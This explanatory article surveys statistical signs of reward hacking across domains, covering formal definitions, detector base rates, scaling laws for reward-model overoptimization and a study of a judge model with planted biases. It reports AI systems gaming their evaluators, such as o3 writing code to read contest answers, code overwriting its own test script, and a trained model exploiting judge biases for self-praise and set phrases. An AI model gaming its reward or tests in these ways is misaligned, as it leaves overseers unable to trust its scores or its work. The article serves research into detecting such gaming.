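# Statistical signs that an optimizer is exploiting its evaluator, compared across domains

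## What exploiting an evaluator means and what would count as a signature

Reward hacking is a failure in which an optimizer raises its score without improving what the designer wanted the score to measure. The optimizer can be any process that searches for high-scoring outputs or behaviour, such as a training algorithm that adjusts a neural network or a simple rule that samples a hundred answers and keeps the best one. Researchers also call the failure specification gaming, reward gaming or, when the score comes from a learned model, reward overoptimization. It occurs in video games, simulated robots, programming and chatbots because designers in these areas optimize a measure that stands in for what they care about. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) gives current examples, including user ratings as a stand-in for helpful conversation, benchmark scores for competence, and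 passing unit tests for working code.

A developer watching a training run usually sees little besides the score. If exploitation left the same statistical trace in a racing game as in a coding assistant, one monitor could detect it in both. Whether any trace is that general is an empirical question, and the answer depends a lot on what counts as exploitation and as a trace.

For example, a school system that rewards or punishes teachers according to test results gives them a reason to look for anything that raises those results. Here the teacher is the optimizer, and the standardized test is the evaluator, meaning whatever assigns the score. The class's result is the proxy score, and what the pupils have learned is the true objective. A teacher can raise the result by teaching well or by changing wrong answers on pupils' answer sheets after the test.

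*Rotten Apples*, by the economists Brian Jacob and Steven Levitt, estimates that serious cheating by teachers or administrators occurred in at least 4–5% of Chicago elementary school classrooms each year. Their method looks for unexpected jumps in a class's scores together with suspicious answer patterns, such as identical blocks of answers from many pupils. In spring 2002, partly on their advice, the Chicago school system retested 117 classrooms under close supervision. Scores in the suspected classes fell by more than a full grade level, according to *Do Incentives Cause Teachers to Cheat?*, a summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research. Classes that had made large gains with normal answer patterns kept those gains. Jacob and Levitt concluded in *Catching Cheating Teachers* that their tools could distinguish cheating from outstanding teaching.

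### Exploitation and what resembles it

Exploitation means raising the proxy score through a flaw in the evaluator without serving the true objective. Real improvement, overfitting to noise and training collapse can all resemble it in some ways. The table gives the typical pattern for each.

| | Proxy score | True objective | Proxy score on a fresh draw from the same evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
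| Exploitation | rises | stalls or falls | stays high |
| Honest improvement | rises | rises | stays high |
| Overfitting to noise | rises | stalls | falls back |
| Training collapse | falls | falls | stays low |

Honest improvement is the hardest to rule out, because a good new strategy can also raise the score suddenly and by a lot. METR, an independent AI evaluation group, warns in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that telling a clever optimization from a brittle hack often takes specific domain knowledge.

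Someone who measures a hundred candidates with a noisy instrument and keeps the top one has partly selected for luck. This is overfitting to noise, and the gain from it disappears when the candidate is measured again with new questions or a new random seed. A gain from exploiting a flaw in the evaluator persists when the measurement is repeated. For example, a program that overwrites its own test script will pass every time. Memorizing leaked test questions falls between the two, since the gain survives a repeat of the same questions but vanishes on new ones.

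In a training collapse, the optimizer breaks down, for instance when a language model starts to repeat one word and every score drops. In their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) observe that a large model that hacks its reward seldom breaks down in this way and more often becomes skilled at impressing its evaluator. A language model can write nonsense in either case, but it is exploiting the evaluator if the nonsense gets a high score.

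Some cases are ambiguous. In some of METR's runs, OpenAI's o3 model wrote code to read the answers to a programming contest, although the task environment contained no answers. METR counted this as reward hacking but conceded that it may not be cheating. No score rose, so by the definition above it was at most an attempt. The distinction between attempts and successes matters when comparing detectors, because some datasets label one and some label the other.

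### Formal definitions

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition of reward hacking. It compares policies, the rules by which a system chooses its next action or word. A proxy is hackable if at least one change of policy would raise the proxy score while lowering true performance. In the paper's example, a robot cleans a house with three rooms, each worth one point to the owner. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because switching from cleaning the bedroom and kitchen to cleaning only the attic raises the proxy score from zero to one while lowering the owner's total from two to one. A proxy that counts the attic and bedroom equally is not hackable, even though it ignores the kitchen, because no change of policy raises its score while lowering the owner's total.

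Unhackable proxies are rare. Skalse and colleagues proved that once a system can vary its action probabilities freely, even within a small range, an unhackable proxy must either give every policy the same score or rank all policies exactly as the true objective does (assuming the true objective distinguishes between policies at all). This follows because a policy's expected reward is a weighted sum of how often the policy takes each action in each situation, with the rewards as the weights. If two such sums never rank a pair of policies in opposite orders anywhere in a region with some volume, they must rank all policies the same way, unless one of them is constant.

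When the list of policies is finite, some imperfect proxies are both useful and safe. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a small condition missing from that result and extends the definition to simulators, where the error is in the simulated physics instead of the reward. The conditions that guarantee a safe proxy for a finite list do not guarantee a safe simulator.

Nearly every evaluator worth using is exploitable in principle, so knowing that a flaw exists does little to show whether an optimizer has used it. Any useful signature has to come from what the optimizer did. Skalse and colleagues write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking", and they call their own definition arguably too strict because it counts policies that no realistic search would reach.

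*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking relative to a base policy, such as ordinary human conduct or a language model before optimization. The proxy must correlate with the true reward on the base policy's behaviour, which excludes scores that never tracked the objective. Reward hacking then occurs when a policy optimized for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. This threshold separates a hacked system from a merely mediocre one, a distinction that the definition of Skalse and colleagues does not make. However, a system that games its tests half the time but still does slightly better than the base policy would not count, even if the gaming were obvious from the transcripts.

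### Three tests for a signature

A signature is a statistic that separates exploitation from honest improvement. To deserve the name domain-independent, it should pass three tests:

1. Separation: it takes different values for exploitation and for an honest improvement of similar size. A rising score fails here, since both produce one.
2. Blindness: an observer can compute it without seeing the true objective.
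3. Transfer: it carries to a new kind of task without retuning. At a minimum it should point in the same direction there, and ideally the same threshold should work.

The blindness test is easy to fail by accident, because researchers normally know the true score in their own experiments. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) guards against this by withholding from its detectors the unbiased judge's score, the bonuses the experimenters planted, and the labels for when hacking began.

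There is already reason for caution about transfer. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) used language models as detectors on several public collections of transcripts. At one common threshold, the four strongest models with full coverage were 10.7–15.9 percentage points less accurate on two collections of long tool-use transcripts than on the rest. Those two collections differ from the others in several ways, so the cause is unclear. All the collections contain language-model output, so they differ from each other much less than a robot differs from a chatbot.

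The Chicago method does well on separation and blindness, but it has no obvious way to transfer, because half of it depends on strings of multiple-choice answers, which essays and robot gaits don't have.

### What an observer needs to see

Signatures also differ in what they require, and the requirement often decides whether anyone can use them outside a laboratory.

- The true score. The observer compares the proxy score with the true objective, or with a reference evaluator, a better or independent one that stands in for it.
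- An intervention. The observer changes something and watches the score, as Chicago did with its supervised retest. The software equivalent is a stricter test setup. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) reruns code that passed a leaky evaluator under a strict one. A pass followed by a failure is suspicious but not conclusive, since the strict version may reject code for unrelated reasons, so the criterion also demands that the code contain a known cheating mechanism.
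- Ordinary logs. These are records that exist anyway: scores, answer sheets, transcripts, the probabilities that a policy assigned to its actions.
- The model's internals. The observer reads activations (the numbers inside a network as it runs) or gradients (the directions in which training pushes its weights).

Wang and colleagues sort detectors in a similar way, into black-, grey- and white-box methods, according to how much of the model they expose. This puts methods that change the test in the same category as methods that only read a log. The two are worth separating because changing the test requires a rough guess about where the flaw is.

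Comparing the proxy with the true score is close to restating the definition of exploitation. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), an arithmetic task inside a small coding environment, a run counts as reward hacking exactly when the proxy reward is 1 and the true reward is 0. A detector with both numbers could hardly go wrong, but a developer who had them would have trained on the true reward. Studies of the gap between the two scores can still show when it opens, how fast it grows, and whether the true score rises before it falls. But the comparison fails the blindness test as a detection method, so the open question is mostly about interventions, logs and internals.

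### Candidate traces and the statistics behind them

The first candidate signature is proxy-true divergence, in which the proxy score keeps rising while performance on the true objective stalls or falls. This follows almost directly from the definition of exploitation, so we should expect to find it in any case of exploitation where someone has measured the true objective.

Another possible signature is an abnormal distribution of rewards. A loophole often gives a fixed and very high reward, so exploiting runs might cluster at one value or score higher than any legitimate run could. Checking for this requires only a log of scores, but the scale must extend above what legitimate runs can reach. METR searched for anomalously high results on one set of tasks but could not do so on another, where scores are capped at 1 and a cheating run can get the same score as a correct one.

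The last candidate is a shift in policy entropy, which measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability over possible next actions or words. Entropy might drop at onset, the point in training when exploitation becomes common, because an optimizer that has found one reliable trick gains little from trying anything else. Such a drop is hard to attribute to exploitation, though, because a policy that has learned the right answer also stops trying alternatives.

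Several standard statistics recur in work on these traces.

- Correlation runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two quantities rise and fall together. At 0 they have no linear relation.
- KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution P has moved from another, Q. It is the sum over all outcomes x of P(x) · log(P(x)/Q(x)), and equals zero only when the two are identical. Wang and colleagues point out its main weakness as a monitor: it compresses every change into one number and so carries no information about the direction of the change.
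- Entropy is −Σ p · log p, summed over the possible actions. With logarithms to base 2, a policy that picks evenly among four actions has an entropy of 2 bits, and one that always picks the same action has an entropy of 0.
- Recall is the share of exploiting runs that trigger an alarm. The false alarm rate is the share of honest runs that do.
- Precision is the share of alarms that are real.
- AUROC is the chance that a detector ranks a random exploiting case above a random honest one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. It does not depend on where one sets the threshold.

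### Base rates

Most of a detector's alarms can be false even when it has good recall and a low false alarm rate. Suppose that 2% of runs exploit the evaluator, and that a detector has 80% recall and a 5% false alarm rate. Out of 10,000 runs, 200 exploit the evaluator, and the detector flags 160 of them. The other 9,800 runs do not exploit it, but the detector flags 5% of those, or 490. Only 160 of the 650 alarms are therefore correct, a precision of about 25%. To reach 50% precision at the same recall, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 1.6%.

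The numbers in this example are not pessimistic. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (Belenky, Itria and Johns, 2026) reports 83% recall at a 5% false alarm rate, with an AUROC of 0.947, for a small detector of cheating in command-line tasks. Exploits make up about a third of the paper's cleaned dataset, and at that share roughly nine in ten alarms would be real. Exploitation can be much rarer outside such datasets. METR found it in 0.7% of o3's runs on one large set of software tasks, but noted that it may have missed some. At that rate, about one in ten alarms from the example's detector would be real. At 5%, the upper end of the Chicago estimate, a little under half of its alarms would be real.

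Rates also vary between tasks for the same model: on one research-engineering task, o3 cheated in every run METR generated. This complicates the transfer test, because a signature could keep the same recall and false alarm rate in a new domain, yet most of its alarms there could be false if exploitation is less common. AUROC would not show the change either, since it compares pairs of exploiting and honest cases, regardless of how rare the exploiting ones are. Both of METR's screening methods had a very high false-positive rate, so METR used them to choose which runs a person should read.

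## Text scored by a reward model: how the gap grows with optimization

Developers often use a reward model to score a chatbot's answers, because no counter or test suite can measure how helpful an answer is. The reward model is a neural network that learns from people's choices between pairs of answers to predict which of two new answers people would prefer. The optimizer searches for text that this network scores highly. Researchers have measured the resulting gap between score and quality in great detail, but much of the gap follows from arithmetic that isn't specific to text.

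### Selection opens a gap by itself

Suppose each candidate answer's score equals its true quality plus an error. Quality and error are independent, and each is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The optimizer generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest score, a method called best-of-n sampling.

Quality and error are independent, so their variances add, and the scores have a standard deviation of √2 ≈ 1.41. By the methods in *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, the highest of 1,000 draws from a normal distribution lies on average about 3.24 standard deviations above the mean. The winning score therefore averages about 3.24 × 1.41 ≈ 4.6. Because quality and error have equal variance, each is expected to contribute half of that, or about 2.3.

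| Candidates (n) | Winning score | Quality of the winner | Error of the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 2.29 |

The gap grows with every increase in n, but more and more slowly. The optimizer has greatly improved quality, and the score overstates that improvement by a factor of two even though the optimizer has not found any loophole.

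*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) proves a more general version. If quality and error are independent and normally distributed, with any variances, the share of a high score that comes from quality is Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error)). If the error has half the standard deviation of quality, 80% of the winner's lead comes from quality. The formula also implies that true quality always rises with the score, so selection on this kind of error can waste effort but cannot make the outcome worse.

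This effect, which decision analysts call the optimizer's curse, does not depend on what the candidates are. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gives the average disappointment as about 85% of the standard deviation of the estimates with three options and about twice the standard deviation with thirty. Those numbers match the case where all the options are equally good, so the winner's whole lead is error. A reader's comment on the statistics blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026) gives the example of companies bidding for a contract, where the lowest bidder has very likely underestimated the cost. *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (2026) studies the same bias in machine learning, where a practitioner trains several models and reports the best one's performance.

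So a gap between score and quality does not prove exploitation. It fails the separation test from the previous section because selection also produces a gap when quality really improves. An observer who can measure true quality could still look for a gap larger than selection would explain, or for a fall in quality.

A reward model's error is a fixed property of the network, so scoring the same text again does not remove it, and the winning answer in the example would score 4.6 again. By the table in the previous section, this looks more like exploitation than overfitting to noise. I don't think the boundary between the two is sharp, because a reward model with thousands of small fixed errors gives an optimizer thousands of very small flaws to exploit. Scoring the winner with a second reward model, trained on different comparisons, would remove whatever part of the error the two models do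 not share.

### Errors with heavy tails

The example depends on the errors being normally distributed, which makes very large errors extremely rare. A distribution has a heavy tail if the chance of an extreme value shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve. Formally, P(X > x) · e^(tx) grows without limit as x increases, for every positive t.

Suppose quality stays normal but the chance of an error above x is 1/x³, for x of at least 1. The largest error is then around 10 among 1,000 answers and around 100 among a million, while the best quality among a million is only about 5. The highest-scoring answer is therefore usually the one with the largest error, whatever its quality. Its expected quality is roughly 0.4 above the average at n = 1,000 and 0.04 at n = 1,000,000, compared with 2.3 and 3.4 when errors are also normal. As n grows, expected quality rises at first and then falls almost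 back to the average.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) connects this to Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. The paper distinguishes a weak form, where pushing the measure too far is useless for the goal, from a strong form, where it is harmful. It proves that the tail of the error distribution determines which form occurs.

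*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) applies the idea to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way to train a chatbot against a reward model. RLHF usually subtracts from the reward a penalty proportional to the KL divergence between the trained policy and the base model. The hope is that a policy close to the base model will produce text that the reward model scores accurately.

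Kwa and colleagues prove that this can fail completely. If the reward has a heavy tail under the base model, some policy achieves an arbitrarily high average reward with a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero, by producing an enormous reward very rarely. Suppose the reward itself now has the 1/x³ tail again, and a policy moves one thousandth of its probability onto outputs with rewards above 10,000, which the base model produces once in a trillion attempts. The average reward rises by at least 10, while the KL divergence is only about 0.001 × ln(10⁹) ≈ 0.02 nats (the unit when using natural logarithms). Moving one hundred-thousandth of the probability onto rewards above a million also adds at least 10 to the average, with a KL divergence of about 0.0003 nats. If the tail were exponential, falling as e^(−x), each of these moves would increase the KL divergence by about 10 nats.

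Such a policy behaves like the base model at least 99.9% of the time, so its true quality is almost the same. A monitor tracking only KL divergence would miss it. A log of individual scores would reveal it immediately because a few scores would be enormous, which somewhat supports the second candidate trace, the abnormal reward distribution.

The negative result holds even if error and quality are dependent, but it shows only that bad policies exist. Whether training finds one depends on the training process, and Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and KL divergence would both keep growing. Their positive result is that true quality rises without limit as the KL penalty weakens, provided that quality and error are independent, both have light tails, and quality has no upper bound. They prove similar results for keeping only outputs that score above a threshold, so the problem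 isn't specific to KL divergence.

Kwa and colleagues then scored 30,000 strings of random tokens with each of two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and one with 7 billion. They also used the larger model to score 16,000 texts from a Llama chat model. The smaller model's scores on random strings looked roughly normally distributed, as did the larger model's scores on the chat model's texts. The distribution of the larger model's scores on random strings was ambiguous.

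Random sampling rarely finds extreme values, so they also searched for token strings with unusually high reward. The best string scored 2.24, while the chat model averaged 0.33. The string was so improbable that using it in 1% of responses would add more than 13 nats of KL divergence from the chat model and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. The theorem describes the opposite case, in which a small divergence produces a large gain in reward. The reward models they measured looked light-tailed, but this isn't conclusive, because there are more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible strings and a light-tailed reward only suggests a light-tailed error.

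If the errors were also independent of quality, more optimization against these models would never do harm. Kwa and colleagues doubt that they are independent, and they give an example in which quality stops rising even though the error has a light tail and meets a natural weaker condition, that it averages zero at every level of quality. In the example, quality is normal with standard deviation 1. The error has a standard deviation of 2 for answers within one unit of average quality and is zero for all others. An answer with a score of 10 is almost certainly within one unit of average quality, because an error of four and a half standard deviations is far more common than a quality ten standard deviations above average. As the score threshold rises, expected quality approaches one unit above average, because a high threshold favours the best answers within that band. Kwa and colleagues instead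 give the limit as the average itself.

*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation* (2025) drops the independence assumption. In one of its examples, large errors occur mostly where the goal is poorly met. Optimization then drives the goal to zero, and does so faster when the error has a lighter tail. This reverses the usual advice about tails, so measuring the tail of a reward model is not enough to predict what optimization will do.

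### Measuring the curve

Plotting true quality against optimization requires a very large number of human judgments, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. This "gold" model is a reference evaluator in the sense of the previous section. The researchers used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, marking the higher-scoring answer in each pair as preferred. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of those labels and kept the rest for testing. They then optimized a language model against each proxy and tracked the gold score, setting the initial model's average to zero and using the gold score's standard deviation as the unit.

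They optimized with best-of-n sampling, which leaves the language model unchanged, and with reinforcement learning (RL) using PPO, a standard algorithm that adjusts the model's weights step by step. For both methods, they measured the amount of optimization by d, the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 nats at n = 1,000.

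Two simple formulas fit the average gold score R:

- Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The coefficients α and β are positive, differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. The gold score rises at first, mostly because of α, and later falls because of β. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results well up to n = 60,000. The RL formula probably fails very close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite. They kept it because the alternatives either extrapolated worse or needed an extra parameter.

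The best-of-n curve peaks where its slope, α − 2βd, is zero, which is at d = α/(2β). The gold score there is α²/(4β). Gao and colleagues plot their fitted coefficients without listing them, so the values used here, α = 0.8 and β = 0.16, are only illustrative. They put the peak at d = 2.5, a KL divergence of 6.25 nats or about 1,400 samples, with a gold score of 1. The table below simplifies the proxy score to a straight line with slope 1. The measured proxy scores grew roughly in proportion to d, but a straight line did not fit them well.

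| Samples (n) | d | Proxy score | Gold score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.18 | 1.18 | 0.72 | 0.46 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 1.90 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 2.43 | 1.00 | 1.43 |
| 10,000 | 2.87 | 2.87 | 0.98 | 1.89 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 3.16 | 0.93 | 2.23 |

The gap widens from the beginning, even while quality is still improving. It equals 0.2d + 0.16d², which has no jump or kink where the gold score starts to fall, so someone who watched only the gap could not tell when to stop. The gold score stays within 6% of its maximum from 100 to 10,000 samples, so a noisy measurement of true quality could easily miss the downturn.

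For reinforcement learning, quality peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to its starting level at d = e^(α/β), about 2.7 times as far out. For best-of-n, it returns to its starting level exactly twice as far out as the peak. These ratios do not depend on α or β, so they would be a fairly strict test of whether the same curves appear in another domain.

Gao and colleagues link the two coefficients to different mechanisms. The proxy score rises roughly linearly in d, and they attribute the difference between its slope and α to selection on noise, the harmless effect described at the start of this section. They attribute β mostly to the proxy's failure on unfamiliar text. For example, if longer answers were better throughout the reward model's training data, the model may have learned that longer is always better. An optimizer will then eventually produce answers so long that the rule no longer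 holds. Wang and colleagues give the same explanation in their survey, that strong optimization moves the policy into regions that the evaluator's training data barely covered.

Independent light-tailed error cannot produce the downturn, so the gold curves are evidence that the error is either not independent or not light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues think error and quality are most likely dependent, because text that activates the proxy's mistaken features also tends to be bad. They also mention that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavy-tailed errors while the open ones did not, and the evidence so far doesn't show which explanation is right.

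### What moves the peak

Larger proxies did better. With 90,000 training comparisons and a policy of 1.2 billion parameters, both best-of-n coefficients changed smoothly, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the proxy's size. In the RL experiments, α stayed almost constant and β fell as the proxy grew. A developer could therefore use a few small proxies to forecast the peak for a larger one.

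More preference data also raised the gold score, but the pattern was less regular. Below about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were hardly better than chance. Training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times did not help, but training on 8,000 different ones helped substantially.

The size of the policy had surprisingly little effect on how much it exploited the proxy. Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores, although the larger policy started from a higher gold score and gained less from optimization. Gao and colleagues compared only these two sizes, so this is weak evidence about today's much larger models. They also expected their policies to be too weak to manipulate an evaluator deliberately, and warned that the curves may not hold for policies that can.

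Reinforcement learning (RL) used far more KL divergence than best-of-n to get the same change in either the proxy or the gold score, so a KL threshold that marked the peak gold score for one method would not transfer to the other, even with the same reward model and the same kind of text. The curves looked much more alike when Gao and colleagues plotted gold score against proxy score, although RL reached a higher peak. Adding a KL penalty to RL had about the same effect on the gold score as stopping early, and it did not improve the gold score at a given KL divergence. Gao and colleagues caution that this last result may be sensitive to the training settings.

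The smooth curves are also averages over many prompts, and a single prompt may not show the trend. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", best-of-10 selected "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. Best-of-100 selected a confused sentence about tornadoes, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Best-of-30,000 selected an answer about potholes, which had the highest proxy score (0.95) and the highest gold score (0.55).

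The study's main limitation is that its gold standard is a model standing in for people, and that model has flaws too. An optimizer can exploit flaws that the gold model shares with the proxy without lowering the gold score. Shared flaws are quite possible because the gold model and the proxies had the same architecture, so the measured gap may understate the gap between the proxy score and what people actually want.

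### Later results on text

The best-supported part of the original finding is the hump, in which quality rises and then falls. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) looked for it in algorithms such as direct preference optimization (DPO), which have no separate reward model and train a language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. They trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using three such algorithms and seven strengths of KL constraint. They measured quality by how often GPT-4 preferred a model's summary to a human-written one.

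Win rates generally rose and then fell as KL divergence increased. With loose constraints, the models did best after only a quarter of the first pass through the data. Small models overoptimized almost immediately, while the largest model showed little or no decline under IPO, one of the three algorithms.

The RL formula of Gao and colleagues fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence, but a quadratic in d, which is essentially the best-of-n formula, did about as well. So the data support a win rate that rises and then falls as d grows, but they don't show which of the two formulas is right. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) likewise describes curves of this shape as common in direct alignment.

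These methods also make the gap harder to observe, since there is no explicit proxy score to compare with quality. Developers can compute an implicit reward from the probabilities that the trained and original models assign to a text. Within each model size, however, Rafailov and colleagues found no discernible relation between the win rate and how accurately this implicit reward ranked preferred answers above rejected ones. The training loss was no better as a guide. Developers ordinarily log both measures, but neither showed when quality had started to fall.

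Gao and colleagues predicted that splitting the same total distance d into k rounds, and training a new reward model on fresh feedback for each, would raise the final gold score by β · d · log k. They derived this from simplifying assumptions and expected it to hold only up to some number of rounds. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) tested repeated rounds in simulations with a gold model. Overoptimization shrank from round to round, but the improvement began to level off after three rounds, roughly as expected from a logarithm. Restarting each round from the base policy was the most robust choice, although it limits how far the policy can be optimized.

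The largest revision concerns preference data, where Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* and give a theoretical reason for it. They model an optimizer that chooses among responses with normally distributed true rewards, using only the results of M pairwise comparisons. The expected gain cannot exceed the smaller of σ√(2K) and σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)), where σ is the standard deviation of the true rewards, K is the limit on KL divergence, and p is the fraction of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt.

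The first limit explains why gains grow with the square root of KL divergence. As in the example of the 1,000 candidates, the best of n normal draws lies roughly √(2 log n) standard deviations above the mean, and the KL divergence of best-of-n is close to log n. The second limit explains why optimization stops helping, since the comparisons contain limited information about which responses are good. A developer should therefore let the KL limit grow in proportion to log M. Even large increases in data add little. If the gain were exactly proportional to √(log M), increasing M from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise it by only about 40%.

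Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They drew 8,192 responses to each of 128 test prompts and recorded the highest gold score that each proxy could reach. The curve a + b√(log M) explained 97–99% of the variation in these peaks with noise-free labels, and about 95–96% when random noise had changed a third of the labels. It fitted clearly better than linear or square-root growth in M. The evidence for the exact form is weaker, because plain log M fitted almost as well and was statistically indistinguishable from it for the smallest proxy. The formula also held when they replaced best-of-n with an idealized version of KL-penalized RL, which reweights existing samples. They did not train any policies, so the formula remains untested for policy training, the kind of optimization developers mostly use.

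### Is the curve specific to text?

About a third of the prompts in that last study were about coding and about a tenth were about mathematics. These prompts widen the range of topics, but the evaluator was still a reward model scoring text, and nobody ran the code. Gao and colleagues saw visually similar results in a second setting, question answering with a web browser, which also involves text. They listed confirming the results in other environments as a priority for future work.

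Image generation is the closest domain to text. *PRDP* (2024) compares two ways of fine-tuning an image model to raise an automatic aesthetic score. The scorer ignores the prompt, so an optimizer can raise the score with an attractive picture of the wrong thing. The method without a KL penalty overoptimized. The other method, with a large enough KL penalty, raised the aesthetic score while keeping the images faithful to their prompts, according to two other scorers not used in training. These comparisons show that proxy and true scores also diverge for images, and that staying near the base model helps. The effect is in the same direction as in text, but the comparisons don't show that it follows the same formula.

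The formula is also hard to test on images in practice. A diffusion model builds an image through many small denoising steps, and *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) explains that the model's KL divergence has no exact expression. One can compute only an upper bound, by adding up the divergence at each step. Values of α and β fitted to that bound would not be comparable with those for text, even if the curve had the same shape.

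In theory, the rising half of the curve should be fairly general, because the limit of σ√(2K) applies to any policy that picks among options with normally distributed true rewards, whether those options are sentences or steering commands. The falling half depends on where a particular evaluator stops being accurate and how bad the outputs are there. A reward model has many small errors, and averaging over many prompts smooths them further, so a gradual decline is plausible. A simulator with one bug in its contact physics, or a game with one endlessly repeatable bonus, gives an optimizer a single large error to find, so I would expect a sudden drop more than a smooth parabola. Gao and colleagues cite earlier work on reinforcement learning that found abrupt transitions in some environments.

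## Answers graded by a judge model with a planted bias

When a reward model's score drifts away from true quality, it is hard to tell which of the model's many small errors the optimizer is exploiting. An experimenter can avoid this problem by planting one known error and observing its effect. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* does this with a judge model, a language model that scores an answer against a rubric (a written list of criteria for the question). Developers use judge models to train language models on tasks such as medical advice.

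The paper's environment, called CHERRL, computes the proxy score as

J_biased = J_unbiased + 0.5 · bonus

J_unbiased is a score between 0 and 1 from a clean judge that applies the rubric and serves as the reference evaluator. A separate judge checks only for the planted feature and sets the bonus to 1 if the answer has it and 0 if not. Two of the researchers graded answers from 24 training steps by hand, and their scores differed from the clean judge's by 0.095 on average.

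The researchers planted four biases in the judge, favoring: certain words, warm closing phrases, self-praise, and a three-part layout. They trained Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, on two datasets, VerInstruct (instructions with checkable constraints) and HealthBench (medical questions). They used GRPO, which samples several answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The model exploited the bias in six of the eight combinations of bias and dataset. The exceptions were the closing phrases on VerInstruct and the three-part layout on HealthBench, perhaps because the model produced them too rarely for the bonus to reinforce them.

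### When exploitation begins

CHERRL's rule for onset needs two signals at each training step t. One is the reward gap over that step's N answers:

G(t) = (1/N) · Σ (J_biased − J_unbiased)

Each difference is either 0 or 0.5, so G(t) is just half the share of answers that earn the bonus. The other signal is shortcut prevalence, the percentage of high-scoring answers whose text matches a pattern for the planted feature:

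M(t) = 100 · (matching answers with J_biased ≥ 0.99) / (all answers with J_biased ≥ 0.99)

This overstates how common the feature is overall. An answer with the bonus needs a clean score of only 0.49 to enter the high-scoring group, while an answer without it needs 0.99.

Onset is the first step at which both signals, smoothed over five steps, reach their thresholds. The researchers tried 12 pairs of thresholds, combining gaps of 0.08, 0.10 and 0.12 with prevalences of 15, 20, 25 and 30%. They took the most frequent result as the onset and the range of all 12 as its uncertainty.

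| Dataset | Planted bias | Onset (step) | Range | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Closing phrases | 68 | 68–79 | 1.02 |
| HealthBench | Words | 91 | 91–95 | 0.91 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 | 460–466 | 0.57 |
| VerInstruct | Words | 116 | 115–161 | 1.09 |
| VerInstruct | Layout | 301 | 301–443 | 0.86 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 | 478–492 | 0.53 |

The latest onset came seven times as late as the earliest, with the same model, algorithm and bonus size. The researchers explain the order by how often each feature accompanied good answers in the first 60 steps, before any exploitation. They measure this with an odds ratio:

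OR = [P(B|T) / (1 − P(B|T))] / [P(B|not T) / (1 − P(B|not T))]

B means the answer has the feature, and T means its clean score is above 0.5. If 10% of good answers and 17% of the others contained self-praise, the odds would be 0.11 and 0.20, giving an odds ratio of about 0.54. With a ratio that low, reinforcing good answers also trains the feature away, so the optimizer takes a long time to learn that the judge rewards it. With a ratio near or above 1, the feature can become more common as answers improve.

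Within each dataset, a lower ratio always went with a later onset. Three runs would fall into that order by chance one time in six, so both datasets would do so one time in 36. This pattern is suggestive, but a follow-up in the same paper weakens the evidence. The researchers repeated two of the runs, VerInstruct layout and HealthBench words, with bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0, and computed each odds ratio over both 30 and 60 steps. They report that the relation held throughout. Yet in five of the six comparisons between the two biases, the word bias had both a lower ratio and an earlier onset. The two runs use different datasets, so other things could account for this, but the odds ratio alone doesn't determine the timing.

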